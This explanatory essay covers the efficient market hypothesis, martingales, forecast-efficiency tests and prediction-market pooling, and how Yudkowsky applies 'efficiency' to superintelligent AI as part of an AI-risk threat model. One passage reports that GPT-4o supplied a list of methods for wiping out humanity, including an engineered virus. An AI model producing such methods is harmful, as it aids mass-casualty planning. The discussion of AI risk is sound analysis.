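# The efficient market hypothesis as a model for superhuman agents

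## What the hypothesis says and why it was applied to superhuman agents

The efficient market hypothesis is the theory in financial economics that the price of an asset, such as a company share, already reflects the information available about it. An investor who has only that information therefore cannot expect to earn more than the usual reward for waiting and for bearing risk. Economists developed the hypothesis to explain why share prices are so hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, later used it as a model for a very capable AI. He argues that anyone who claims to foresee such a system's mistakes deserves roughly the scepticism that an economist has for someone offering a foolproof stock tip.

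Unlike a market, an AI system does not consist of many people trading against each other for money. How well the comparison holds depends on which parts of a market make its prices hard to beat.

### Prices, returns and arbitrage

A share is a claim on part of a company's future payments to its owners. Its price is the level at which people want to sell exactly as many shares as others want to buy. A return is the gain over some period as a percentage of the starting price. An investor who pays $100, collects a $1 dividend and after a year holds a share worth $104 has earned 5%. Most of that may be ordinary compensation for waiting and taking risk. If a model of the return investors require puts this compensation at 4%, the remaining percentage point is an abnormal return. The hypothesis concerns only abnormal returns that somebody could have expected beforehand, not those due to luck.

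A person's expectations depend on their information set, which is everything they know when the price forms. An amateur's might be last year's prices and the newspapers, while a finance director's includes next week's earnings.

Arbitrage carries information into prices. Textbooks often reserve the word for riskless trades, but here it means any trade that aims to profit from a mispricing. As Jones and Netter explain in their encyclopedia article *Efficient Capital Markets*, shares that look too cheap or too expensive give investors a reason to trade, and their trading moves the price towards the value of the company's future payments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a toy case in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Suppose nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario, and Nintendo shares sell for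 a dollar. One hedge fund finds out about the game and rushes to buy. Each purchase pushes the price up and shrinks the bargain. The fund makes money and, without meaning to, puts what it knows into the price. An uncle who later buys Nintendo at $14.81 because he likes the game is too late, since the sellers have heard of Mario too.

### What "fully reflect" means

The standard statement of the hypothesis comes from University of Chicago economist Eugene Fama. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, but admitted that this definition is too general to test. A test also needs a theory of the return that investors require. Given such a theory, a price fully reflects a set of information if no trading rule that uses only that information has an expected profit above the required return. Fama conceded that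 test results therefore depend on the theory as well as on the market. If a researcher finds a profitable rule, prices may be wrong, or the researcher's theory of risk may be.

Fama sorted the evidence by information set, which gives three forms of the hypothesis.

| Form | Information set | Who cannot expect abnormal returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices and returns | People who look for patterns in price charts |
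| Semi-strong | All public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits | People who also study accounts and news |
| Strong | Private information as well | Company officers and others with inside knowledge |

Each set contains the one above it, so a market can satisfy the weak form and fail the semi-strong. Reviewing the evidence in 1970, Fama found nothing important against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. He used the three categories to locate the level of information at which it breaks down. Jones and Netter treat the strong form mainly as a limiting case, because it would require share prices to reflect what a company's officers privately know about it.

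A market must be efficient if trading costs nothing, everyone gets all information free, and everyone agrees on what it implies. No real market meets these conditions, but Fama pointed out that they are sufficient, not necessary. For instance, disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently evaluate the information better than the evaluation implicit in the market price. The extension to AI relies heavily on this exception, which makes efficiency depend on investors' skill as well as their access to information.

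The idea had existed for seventy years by then. Louis Bachelier defended a thesis at the Sorbonne in 1900 that rested on the principle that a speculator's expected gain is zero, as Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues (2000) recount in *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*. Mathematicians used his work, but economists mostly overlooked it until the 1950s, when statisticians with new computing power began to find that share price changes looked random. *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 1965, reprinted 2015) showed that, under fairly general assumptions, price changes in a market that anticipates well are uncorrelated with earlier changes. Random price changes therefore didn't imply that prices had nothing to do with the fortunes of companies, as some people had concluded. Fama's review followed in 1970. In 1981 Robert Shiller argued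 that share indices swing too widely for the dividends behind them, and many took this as evidence that speculation drives prices. Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Lars Peter Hansen, though the prize did not settle their dispute. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, in *Lars P. Hansen, Robert J. Shiller, and Eugene Fama Shared Nobel Prize*, the Swedish academy credited the three with an understanding of prices that relies partly on risk and partly on behavioural biases and market frictions.

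### Efficient prices need not be wise, fair or exact

A price is a fact about supply and demand, and calling it "efficient" does not mean that people deserve what they earn or that hedge fund managers are wise. The word still causes a good deal of confusion. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a book about when individuals can expect to outdo established institutions, describes people who take it as praise. They think economists approve of a cold machine deciding that some workers ought to earn $9 an hour.

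An efficient price also does not have to be close to the truth. Yudkowsky gives the example of a stock with a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0. The price may well jump, and some of the previous day's trades will then look like mistakes, but nobody could have expected to profit by trading on these odds. Likewise, price movements after a new poll are not a flaw in a prediction market (an exchange where people bet on events such as elections), because new information should move the price.

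In this example a rise is also more likely than a fall, so "nobody can predict the direction" is a common but loose way of stating the hypothesis. Real stock markets go up on most days. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the possible explanation that a high chance of a small rise balances a low chance of a larger fall, with inflation adding some upward drift. In an efficient market, an observer cannot predict the average move beyond the ordinary reward for time and risk.

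### From prices to estimates

A price is efficient relative to a given observer if that observer cannot predict its errors on average. This definition doesn't require a market, and Yudkowsky uses an example to extend it to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Suppose someone asks the AI how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. Its answer will not be exact, because that would take a finer measurement of the Sun's mass than any instrument is likely to provide. But it would be odd to predict that the answer will be 10% too low because the AI might not allow for how light hydrogen atoms are. The AI knows that they are light, and it can also find and correct for any other reason a person has to expect an undercount, so the person cannot predict the error that remains.

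Yudkowsky reuses the example in other texts with different details. In one, the error is an overestimate, and in the 2025 supplement, the estimate comes from visiting aliens who have done science for millennia longer than humans. The argument is the same each time, and its main premise is still that the agent can think of anything the observer can.

Efficiency in this sense is always relative to an observer. A stock's price may be efficient relative to an amateur but inefficient relative to a director who knows of a coming merger, and perhaps also relative to the best hedge fund managers. Yudkowsky adds that economists do not think today's markets are efficient relative to a superintelligence, and he suggests that "relative efficiency" might be a better name for the concept. Fama's three forms define efficiency relative to a set of information, while Yudkowsky's version also depends on how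 well the observer can reason from that information.

The fullest definitions are in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki that explained ideas from AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want). An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if the observer cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Only epistemic efficiency has a counterpart in asset markets, since a market price is comparable to an estimate but not to a strategy. An agent that meets both definitions relative to all of humanity and in every domain is called "efficient" and, according to the entry, would almost certainly be a superintelligence.

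If Anyone Builds It restates the pair with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if he cannot predict any of the ways her predictions are wrong, and instrumentally efficient if he cannot predict any of the ways she fails to get what she wants. For actions, this definition is slightly weaker than Arbital's wording. Suppose Bob thinks of ten plans, one of which would beat Alice's, but he cannot tell which. Taken literally, Arbital's comparison with the best plan Bob can think of might count against Alice, while the later definition would not. The weaker reading is probably the intended one, because the Arbital entry opens by describing errors that the observer can "systematically predict in advance".

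Both texts require more of an agent than being better than people on average. A moderately better chess player will win most games but still make some blunders that the weaker player correctly recognises. According to If Anyone Builds It, relative efficiency begins when the gap is so wide that a player who sees a bad-looking move doubts their own analysis instead. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is in that position relative to most human players, but not relative to the strongest chess programs. For estimates, Arbital explicitly requires that the agent be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any human or human institution uses. If the truth sometimes lay among possibilities that people can consider and the agent cannot, people would predict better than the agent in those cases, even if it was much better on average.

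A commenter on the Arbital entry tries to derive the property from two assumptions. The first is that an AI corrects any bias it knows it has. The second is that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own estimates. If a human could predict some error, the AI could predict it too, and would already have removed it. The argument works if "better" means better in every case. But then the second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, because a sceptic doubts that a system always sees its own mistakes before outsiders do.

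Yudkowsky and Soares regret the word "efficient" and would have preferred "inexploitable prices hypothesis". For heavily traded shares the two names mean much the same thing, since anyone who can foresee a price fall has a chance to profit from it. But Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* also uses "inexploitable" for markets such as housing, where a buyer may see that a house is overpriced and still have no way to profit from knowing it. "Inexploitable" is the worse name for AI, because the part of the hypothesis that could carry over to an agent is the absence of predictable error. Nobody trades against an AI's count of hydrogen atoms, so an observer can't use the absence of profit to judge whether the count is biased.

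### What the analogy is for

Its main use is to answer claims that a very capable AI will do X to achieve Y, when the speaker or a listener can think of a better way to achieve Y. *If Anyone Builds It* takes its example from the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it. Many viewers could think of a better plan. In December 2024, its authors asked GPT-4o for more effective methods and received a long list that included an engineered virus. The list shows that the film's supposedly brilliant AI overlooked alternatives that were easy to find, though it does not prove that any of them would work.

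When believers in efficient markets hear that somebody earns a steady income by selling options (contracts that pay the buyer if a price moves far enough) with a simple method, they suspect that the method will one day lose everything it has gained, rather than that the market has missed an easy profit. According to Arbital, a human who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates deserves at least as much scepticism.

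Even for share prices, this is a presumption with exceptions. The entry's example is only that nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in the largest American companies a month ahead. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that friends of its authors made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect stocks, and its companion page says Warren Buffett gained twelve billion dollars in six years on Bank of America. These cases would refute a claim that nobody can ever know better than the market, but they barely weaken a claim about most people and most prices. An analogy to AI can therefore rely only on the weaker claim.

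People also disagree about how much the idea contributes to arguments about AI risk. One commenter on Arbital had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. In the commenter's view, the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, and assuming such a system even makes the problem easier. A reply in the same thread defends efficiency as a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, but grants that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. That seems right, because a system can be dangerous while still making errors that people can foresee. The analogy does give a reason to reject the hope that a far more capable agent will fail through an oversight its human critics have already noticed, but only if the agent is efficient relative to those critics.

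The definitions do not settle whether any agent would be efficient. In a market, people who spot an error get paid for removing it, but it is unclear what would find and remove the errors of a single agent with no competitors. Some mispricings last for years even though professionals can see them, so an agent might also have known, lasting biases. Gathering information and computing take resources, so even a very capable agent may leave some errors in place, and people may have private knowledge that it lacks. The records of fund managers and trading machines offer some evidence on how hard prices are to beat, and for whom. Extending the hypothesis from estimates to actions needs a separate argument, because markets do not choose strategies. An observer who sees an agent do something that looks stupid also has to work out whether it has made a mistake or has a goal the observer does not know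 about.

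## Why an efficient estimate has no predictable error

In an efficient market, trading on information that prices already reflect is like betting on a fair coin. A player may win or lose a lot, but no system of choosing the stakes gives an expected profit. The mathematics doesn't depend on there being traders, so it also applies to a single agent's estimates if the agent uses its information properly.

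### The fair-game condition

Fama states the hypothesis as an equation about averages. Let r be a share's return over the next month and m the return that investors require. The abnormal return is then z = r − m. Let Φ (the Greek letter phi) stand for an information set, and write E[z | Φ] for the expected value of z given Φ, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Prices fully reflect Φ if

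E[z | Φ] = 0.

Fama calls abnormal returns with this property a "fair game" with respect to Φ. If m were defined as the share's actual average return given Φ, instead of coming from a separate theory, the equation would hold by definition in every market, even a very inefficient one.

A trading rule uses the information in Φ to set a stake, a, on each share, where a is negative if the rule bets on a fall. Anyone who knows Φ can work out a before the month begins, so the rule's expected abnormal profit on that share is a × E[z | Φ] = a × 0 = 0. The expected total across all shares is therefore also zero. This holds even if the rule varies its stakes, for example by putting $1,000 into a share after three bad days and $100 into it otherwise. The proof fails for a director who knows next week's earnings, because the director's stake depends on something outside Φ that also affects z.

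The investor still earns m on average, so the condition does not make shares a bad investment. Fama shows that if expected returns are never negative, no rule for switching between a share and cash has a higher expected profit than holding the share. But he notes that investors may accept a negative expected return on a share that tends to rise when others fall, because it works like insurance. Cash would then beat that share on average, even in an efficient market.

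### Samuelson's proof

Samuelson's theorem explains why price changes should be unpredictable even when the thing being priced is predictable. The simplest case is a futures contract, an agreement that sets a price now for delivery at a later date. Let S be the spot price (the ordinary market price) on the delivery date. Suppose the futures price always equals the expected value of S given current information Φ. Today's futures price is then F₀ = E[S | Φ₀], and tomorrow's will be F₁ = E[S | Φ₁].

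Traders forget nothing overnight, so Φ₁ contains everything in Φ₀. The law of iterated expectations, a basic rule of probability, says that today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation is just today's expectation. Therefore

E[F₁ | Φ₀] = E[ E[S | Φ₁] | Φ₀ ] = E[S | Φ₀] = F₀.

A trader who expects tomorrow's estimate to be higher on average already has a reason to raise today's. Fama credits the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot with the same result. A sequence of prices with this property is called a martingale, which Sheffield (2019) defines in *Martingales and risk neutral probability*: "Given all I know today, expected price tomorrow is the price today." Samuelson then extends the result to prices that grow by a constant average percentage, which allows for a required return.

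Suppose a commodity that normally costs $80 costs $100 after a bad harvest. Each month the price moves halfway back to $80, plus or minus a random shock of $4. Traders therefore expect the spot price to be about $90 in one month and $85 in two, so a futures contract for delivery in two months costs $85 today. After one month the spot price will be $94 or $86, which makes the futures price $87 or $83. Those two futures prices average $85, so traders expect no change in the futures price even though they expect the spot price to fall.

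The market for VIX futures comes close to this textbook case. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Nobody can buy the index itself, so arbitrage does not tie VIX futures to the index the way it ties other futures to their underlying assets. The index has predictable movements, but Wahal, Mehra and Aragon (2018), in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*, found no predictable movements in VIX futures, either carried over from the index or of their own.

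### Large moves with an expected change of zero

A martingale can make large moves even though its expected change is zero. Yudkowsky's stock has a 30% chance of gaining $10 and a 20% chance of losing $15, so its expected change is zero, but it moves by an average of $6, ignoring direction. Someone who always bets on a rise will be right in 60% of the cases where the price moves. Over ten typical periods, this person gains $10 three times, loses $15 twice and breaks even.

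The same thing happens to beliefs. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and the first nine flips all come up heads. The probability of heads on any later flip is now 10/11, so a contract that pays $1 if the hundredth flip is heads should cost 90.9 cents. The tenth flip will probably be heads too, which would raise the price to 91.7 cents. If it is tails, the price drops to 83.3 cents. A rise is ten times as likely as a fall but only a tenth as large, so the average change is zero even though the price will probably rise.

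Early writers on efficient markets assumed that prices follow a random walk, in which price changes are independent and always come from the same probability distribution. This is a stronger assumption than a martingale, which restricts only the average change. If a share moves by about 1% on ordinary days and 10% on the day of an earnings report, an observer can predict the size of the next move from the calendar, which a random walk does not allow. The price can still be a martingale if the average change is zero on both kinds of day.

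In *My Life in Finance*, Fama says that Samuelson and Mandelbrot showed the random walk to be too strong a condition for market efficiency. He also says that early tests mistakenly treated any correlation between successive returns as evidence against efficiency. Returns can be correlated in an efficient market if the return that investors require changes gradually. An efficient AI agent may likewise be predictable in many ways. People may know which questions it finds hard, or that its next revision will be large, without being able to improve on its estimate.

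### The same condition for an agent

Let X be some quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest. An agent's estimate is X̂ and its error is e = X − X̂. Let A be everything the agent knows and O everything the observer knows, including the estimate. The agent is efficient relative to this observer if

E[e | O] = 0.

This follows if the agent knows everything the observer knows and its estimate is the expected value of X given A. The second condition means that E[e | A] = 0. By the law of iterated expectations, E[e | O] = E[ E[e | A] | O ] = 0. Yudkowsky's argument about hydrogen atoms in the Sun has the same structure.

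The second assumption is harder to justify. An agent may know a fact but fail to see what follows from it, and a person who does see it can predict the agent's error. The proof excludes such failures by assuming that the agent calculates its estimate correctly from everything it knows, so it cannot show that any real agent is efficient.

Arbital's claim that an observer cannot predict "directional biases" should refer to the average error. Suppose an agent estimates the cost of each building project at its expected value, and a few such projects cost far more than the rest. Most of its estimates will turn out too high, but lowering them would make the average error worse. If the agent reports the median cost instead, its average error becomes predictable even though it has made no mistake. The observer therefore needs to know which quantity the agent is reporting, which is a version of the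 joint hypothesis problem.

Fama's three forms have counterparts for agents.

| Form | What the observer knows | A pattern that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The agent's past estimates and errors | Its sales forecasts have run 5% too high for years, and the next ones do too |
| Semi-strong | Everything that the observer and the agent both know | Its forecasts are too low in holiday weeks, although it has the calendar |
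| Strong | Things the agent does not know as well | The observer has seen a large unannounced order and knows that the forecast is too low |

An agent can satisfy the strong form against every observer only if it knows everything they know. If a person has looked at a coin under a cup, and an agent that hasn't seen it estimates a 50% chance of heads, the person can predict the agent's error exactly.

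The forms are also less neatly nested than they are in a market, where public information includes past prices. A system that answers each question without a record of its earlier answers may lack information about its past errors. An observer who has kept that record can then correct the system, so the weak form may fail because of missing memory even if the system reasons perfectly from the information it has.

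### Unpredictable errors can be large

A forecaster can pass these tests while knowing almost nothing. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, in no particular pattern, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. On wet days the forecast is 70 percentage points too low, and on dry days it is 30 points too high, so the average error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. An observer who knows only how often it rains and the forecaster's record cannot improve on the forecast.

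A better forecaster might give an 80% chance of rain on a third of days and 5% on the rest, and be right about both probabilities. This forecaster's errors also average zero, but they are much smaller. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second about 0.085. To predict the first forecaster's errors, an observer would need to see the sky or the second forecaster's numbers.

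An accurate forecaster can also be inefficient if its errors are predictable. A scale that always reads 1% too heavy is accurate enough for most purposes, but anyone who knows about the fault can correct the reading. Calling an agent efficient is therefore a weak claim unless the observer knows a lot. The claim that a superintelligence is efficient is strong because the observers include all of humanity.

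### How to test one forecaster

An observer who searches a long record of errors will find patterns in it by chance. *My Life in Finance* recounts that Fama, as a student, invented forecasting schemes for a professor who ran a stock market forecasting service. The schemes always worked on the data he had used to design them, but the professor insisted on trying them on new data, where they invariably failed. To test an agent fairly, the observer likewise has to state the pattern before seeing the errors that are supposed to confirm it.

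The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a standard test in 1969. The observer fits a straight line to past outcomes and forecasts:

outcome = c + b × forecast + remaining error.

For an efficient forecaster, c should be 0 and b should be 1. Suppose instead that events given a 20% chance happen 30% of the time, and events given an 80% chance happen 70% of the time. The slope b is then (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.67. This forecaster is overconfident, and an observer can improve the forecasts by moving them towards the middle. The observer can also regress the errors on anything else known when the forecast was made. If the forecaster is efficient, every coefficient should be zero.

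Fama used a regression of this kind in 1975 to extract the inflation forecast contained in interest rates. Earlier researchers had used later inflation to explain the interest rate. Fama instead used the interest rate to predict inflation, because a regression estimates the average of the predicted variable for each value of the predictor. His model assumed that lenders expected a constant inflation-adjusted return. This assumption fitted the years 1953 to 1971 reasonably well but, by his own account, no later period, so a relationship that held in past data may not last.

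An observer can test a forecaster's efficiency before the outcome is known if the forecaster revises an estimate of the same event several times. William Nordhaus used this test in a 1987 paper on forecasting efficiency. Samuelson's proof applies to revisions as well as price changes, so earlier revisions should not predict later ones. A forecaster might cut an estimate of next year's economic growth from 3.0% to 2.7% and then to 2.4%. If such cuts are usually followed by more cuts, the forecaster is taking in bad news too slowly, because an efficient forecaster would have made the whole cut at once.

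In 2021, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test based on the size of a forecaster's revisions. If p is the probability the forecaster gives to an event, the forecaster's uncertainty can be measured by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. If the forecaster satisfies the martingale condition, the expected sum of squared changes in p equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is because when p changes by d, its square becomes p² + 2pd + d². Since d averages zero, the middle term also averages zero, and the expected rise in p² is the expected value of d². Uncertainty is p − p², and p does not change on average, so uncertainty falls on average by the same amount.

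A forecaster who starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25. If the forecaster ends up certain, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.25 on average, however many steps there are. A single jump to 0 or 1 gives 0.5² = 0.25. If the forecaster first moves to 0.75, then jumps to 1 with a probability of 75% or to 0 with a probability of 25%, the squared changes add up to 0.125 or 0.625, and their weighted average is again 0.25. The average is the same if the first move is down to 0.25. One erratic path therefore doesn't show that the forecaster overreacts to news, but an average well above 0.25 over many questions suggests it. An average well below 0.25 suggests that the steps are too small and too predictable.

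A forecaster can also pass this test easily without knowing anything, by staying at 0.5 forever. Its movement and its fall in uncertainty are then both zero, so the two sides are equal.

### Language models that drift towards their first answer

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale condition to language models, which often write out a chain of reasoning before giving a final answer. If a model's first stated probability makes proper use of the information available to the model, an observer should not be able to predict from that probability which way further reasoning will move it on average.

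The experiments covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered questions from forecasting sites, discussed opinions from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments), and used a paper's reviews to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept it. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It did this with instructions to stick to its first view, with instructions to think critically, and with neither. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed in it from 0 to 1.

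The Martingale Score is the slope in a regression of the change in belief on the earlier belief. With a slope of 0.1, the expected update is six percentage points higher when the model starts at 80% than when it starts at 20%. A positive slope therefore means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. Each type of question was tested with 18 combinations of model and instructions.

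| Questions | Average slope, step-by-step reasoning | Significantly positive, step by step | Significantly positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

An observer who knew only a model's earlier answer could therefore usually predict something about its next one. The slopes are small, but each measures a single reasoning step, and the effects can add up over a long chain. Telling a model to think critically hardly helped. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when the model was told to stick to its first view, and the margins of error overlap. Debate on forecasting questions is an exception, where 12 of 18 slopes were below zero and none of them was statistically distinguishable from zero.

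He and colleagues call the pattern "belief entrenchment" and interpret it as a form of confirmation bias. Random noise in GPT-4o's scores is unlikely to explain it, because if GPT-4o scores an early belief too high, the next change will look too low, which pushes the slope down. But if GPT-4o systematically reads cautious opening sentences as doubt, that could push the slope up. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, but each check covered only about twenty problems and would not reveal a bias that the evaluators share with GPT-4o.

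Even with perfect measurement, a positive slope shows only that at least one of the two beliefs is wrong. The model may have become too entrenched in its view, or its first answer may have been too cautious. The forecasting results favour the first explanation, because settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, the fitted score was slightly better than 0.25 at a slope of zero and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25, so these models were poor forecasters at either slope. The paper's claim to demonstrate causality here is too strong for a comparison between settings, even with statistical controls. It acknowledges that it does not demonstrate the link for paper decisions, and attributes this to noise in conference decisions.

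A slope of zero would not prove that a model is efficient. If a model raised every probability by ten points as it reasoned, an observer could predict each change, but the slope would be zero because the change does not depend on the starting belief. A model that never changed its probabilities would also score zero. The paper suggests that developers could train models to reduce the score, but a model could learn to do so by ignoring evidence. He and colleagues would count such training as support for their measure only if the Brier score also improved.

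## How a market pools knowledge, and what does the pooling inside one agent

Observers cannot predict an agent's errors if the agent knows everything they know and reasons correctly from it. No trader in a market knows that much, but prices can still be hard to beat because trading combines what many people know. A single agent needs another way to pool that knowledge.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

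The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy depends on. A committee of experts might master the scientific part, but a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will soon be gone. Statistics leave out such details because they group together things that differ in place or quality.

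Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the few people who know change what they buy and sell. The price goes up, and thousands of tin users economise, though hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce.

Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information might reach the same result as a market. Even that mind would have to attach something like a price to each resource, since it could not rework its whole plan after every small change. He objected that economists who start with such a mind "assume the problem away", because they never explain how it got the information. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence knows everything people know, though it doesn't prove that no agent could know all of it. Hayek was thinking of human planners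 with statistical tables. A machine that reads the original records would lose less detail, but it would still miss whatever nobody wrote down.

### A market that learns although its traders do not

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a model with a formula for the pooling, which Hayek does not give. Traders bet on an event through a contract that pays $1 if it happens. They all follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If the contract costs m and a trader gives the event a higher probability p, the trader stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it. If p is lower than m, the trader stakes a fraction (m − p)/m on the event not happening.

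The two sides of the market balance at exactly one price, which is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their shares of total wealth:

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose Ann and Carl have $100 each. Ann gives the event an 80% chance and Carl gives it 40%, so the price is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. Ann stakes half her money and gets 83⅓ contracts at 60 cents. Carl stakes a third of his on the other side, where a contract costs 40 cents, and also gets 83⅓. If the event happens, Ann will have $133.33 and Carl $66.67, so their wealth shares will be 2/3 and 1/3. If they then bet on another event of the same kind with the same beliefs, the price will be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67.

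Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, gives the same numbers. If we treat each trader's wealth share as the probability that the trader's belief is right, Ann's probability rises from 1/2 to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3. Had the event not happened, the next price would have been 0.50. A 60% chance of a price of 0.67 and a 40% chance of a price of 0.50 average 0.60, so by the market's own odds the price is a martingale.

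Neither trader has changed their mind, so all the learning comes from the transfer of money. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 equally rich traders betting repeatedly on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The traders had fixed beliefs about that probability, spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far.

They also prove a guarantee for any series of events, even one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee is stated in log loss, which is −ln q when something happens to which the forecaster gave probability q. The market's total log loss exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. The bound holds because a trader's wealth grows faster the more their forecasts beat the price, but can never exceed all the money in the market. With 100 equally rich traders,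 the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per event over 1,000 events.

The guarantee only makes the market about as accurate as its best trader. If events of this kind actually happen 90% of the time, nearly all the money will eventually go to Ann and the price will settle near her estimate of 0.80. The price is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs, so it can't move outside their range, and an observer who knows the true frequency can predict the error. The result also depends on how traders bet. If a trader with good forecasts stakes money badly, a Kelly bettor with worse forecasts may end up with the wealth and make the price less accurate.

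### The same computation in one program

A computer program can pool knowledge this way without traders or money. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade a contract on each possible outcome, raising a contract's price when people buy and lowering it when they sell. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) show that such a program is also a method for deciding how much to trust each of several advisers. Computer scientists call these advisers experts, and they can be people, models or simple rules.

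The program sets up a simulated market with one contract per expert. After each round it gives every expert a loss between 0 and 1 and records a sale of that expert's contract in proportion to the loss, which lowers the contract's price. The prices add up to 1, and the program uses them as the experts' weights in the next round. Under a pricing rule that the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets, an expert's weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η controls how strongly prices react. Weighted Majority, a learning algorithm from the 1990s, uses the same weights. With η = ln 2, each unit of loss halves an expert's weight, so two experts whose losses differ by one get 2/3 and 1/3, as Ann and Carl did.

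An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. Chen and Vaughan derive a bound on regret from the limit on how much money the market maker can lose. For Weighted Majority with N experts and T rounds, regret is at most 2√(T ln N). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. The bound per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

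Prices must not react too fast. Suppose two experts take turns being wrong, and a program always puts its full weight on whichever has done better so far. If the order is unlucky, the program switches to each expert just before that expert's bad round and loses almost every time, while each expert loses only half the time.

So one agent can reproduce this part of what a market does if it has several internal forecasts and regularly finds out which were right. The second requirement is hard to meet for forecasts about distant or unprecedented events. A real market also pays people to find new information, whereas the program only reweights the advice it already has. Its guarantee covers only the experts inside the program, so a person outside may still forecast better than all of them.

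### Two bits that a price does not combine

Averaging beliefs is also a poor way to combine evidence. Suppose Ann and Carl both start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that is four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. Each now puts the probability at 80%, so the price is 0.80. Someone who had seen both clues would put the odds at 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Traders could close this gap by drawing conclusions from the price, but the traders in the Kelly model never do.

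In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) study traders who learn from the price. Each trader sees one private bit, a 0 or a 1, and bids what they expect the contract to pay. The price is the average bid, and everybody uses it to work out what the others may have seen. Suppose there are two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the contract pays $1 if at least one of them is 1. Ann sees 0 and bids $0.50. Carl sees 1 and bids $1. The price is $0.75, so Ann realises Carl must have seen a 1, and in the next round both bid $1.

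If the contract instead pays $1 only when the bits differ, this process never starts. Whatever Ann sees, there is a 50% chance that Carl's bit is different, so she bids $0.50, and so does he. Neither learns anything from this price, so it stays at $0.50 forever, even though their two bits together determine the payout.

According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, if the contract is a weighted threshold function, the price is sure to reach the right answer whatever probabilities the traders start with. Such a contract gives each bit a weight and pays if the weighted sum reaches a set level. The market then needs at most as many rounds as there are traders. For every other contract, some starting probabilities leave the price stuck before it reaches the right answer.

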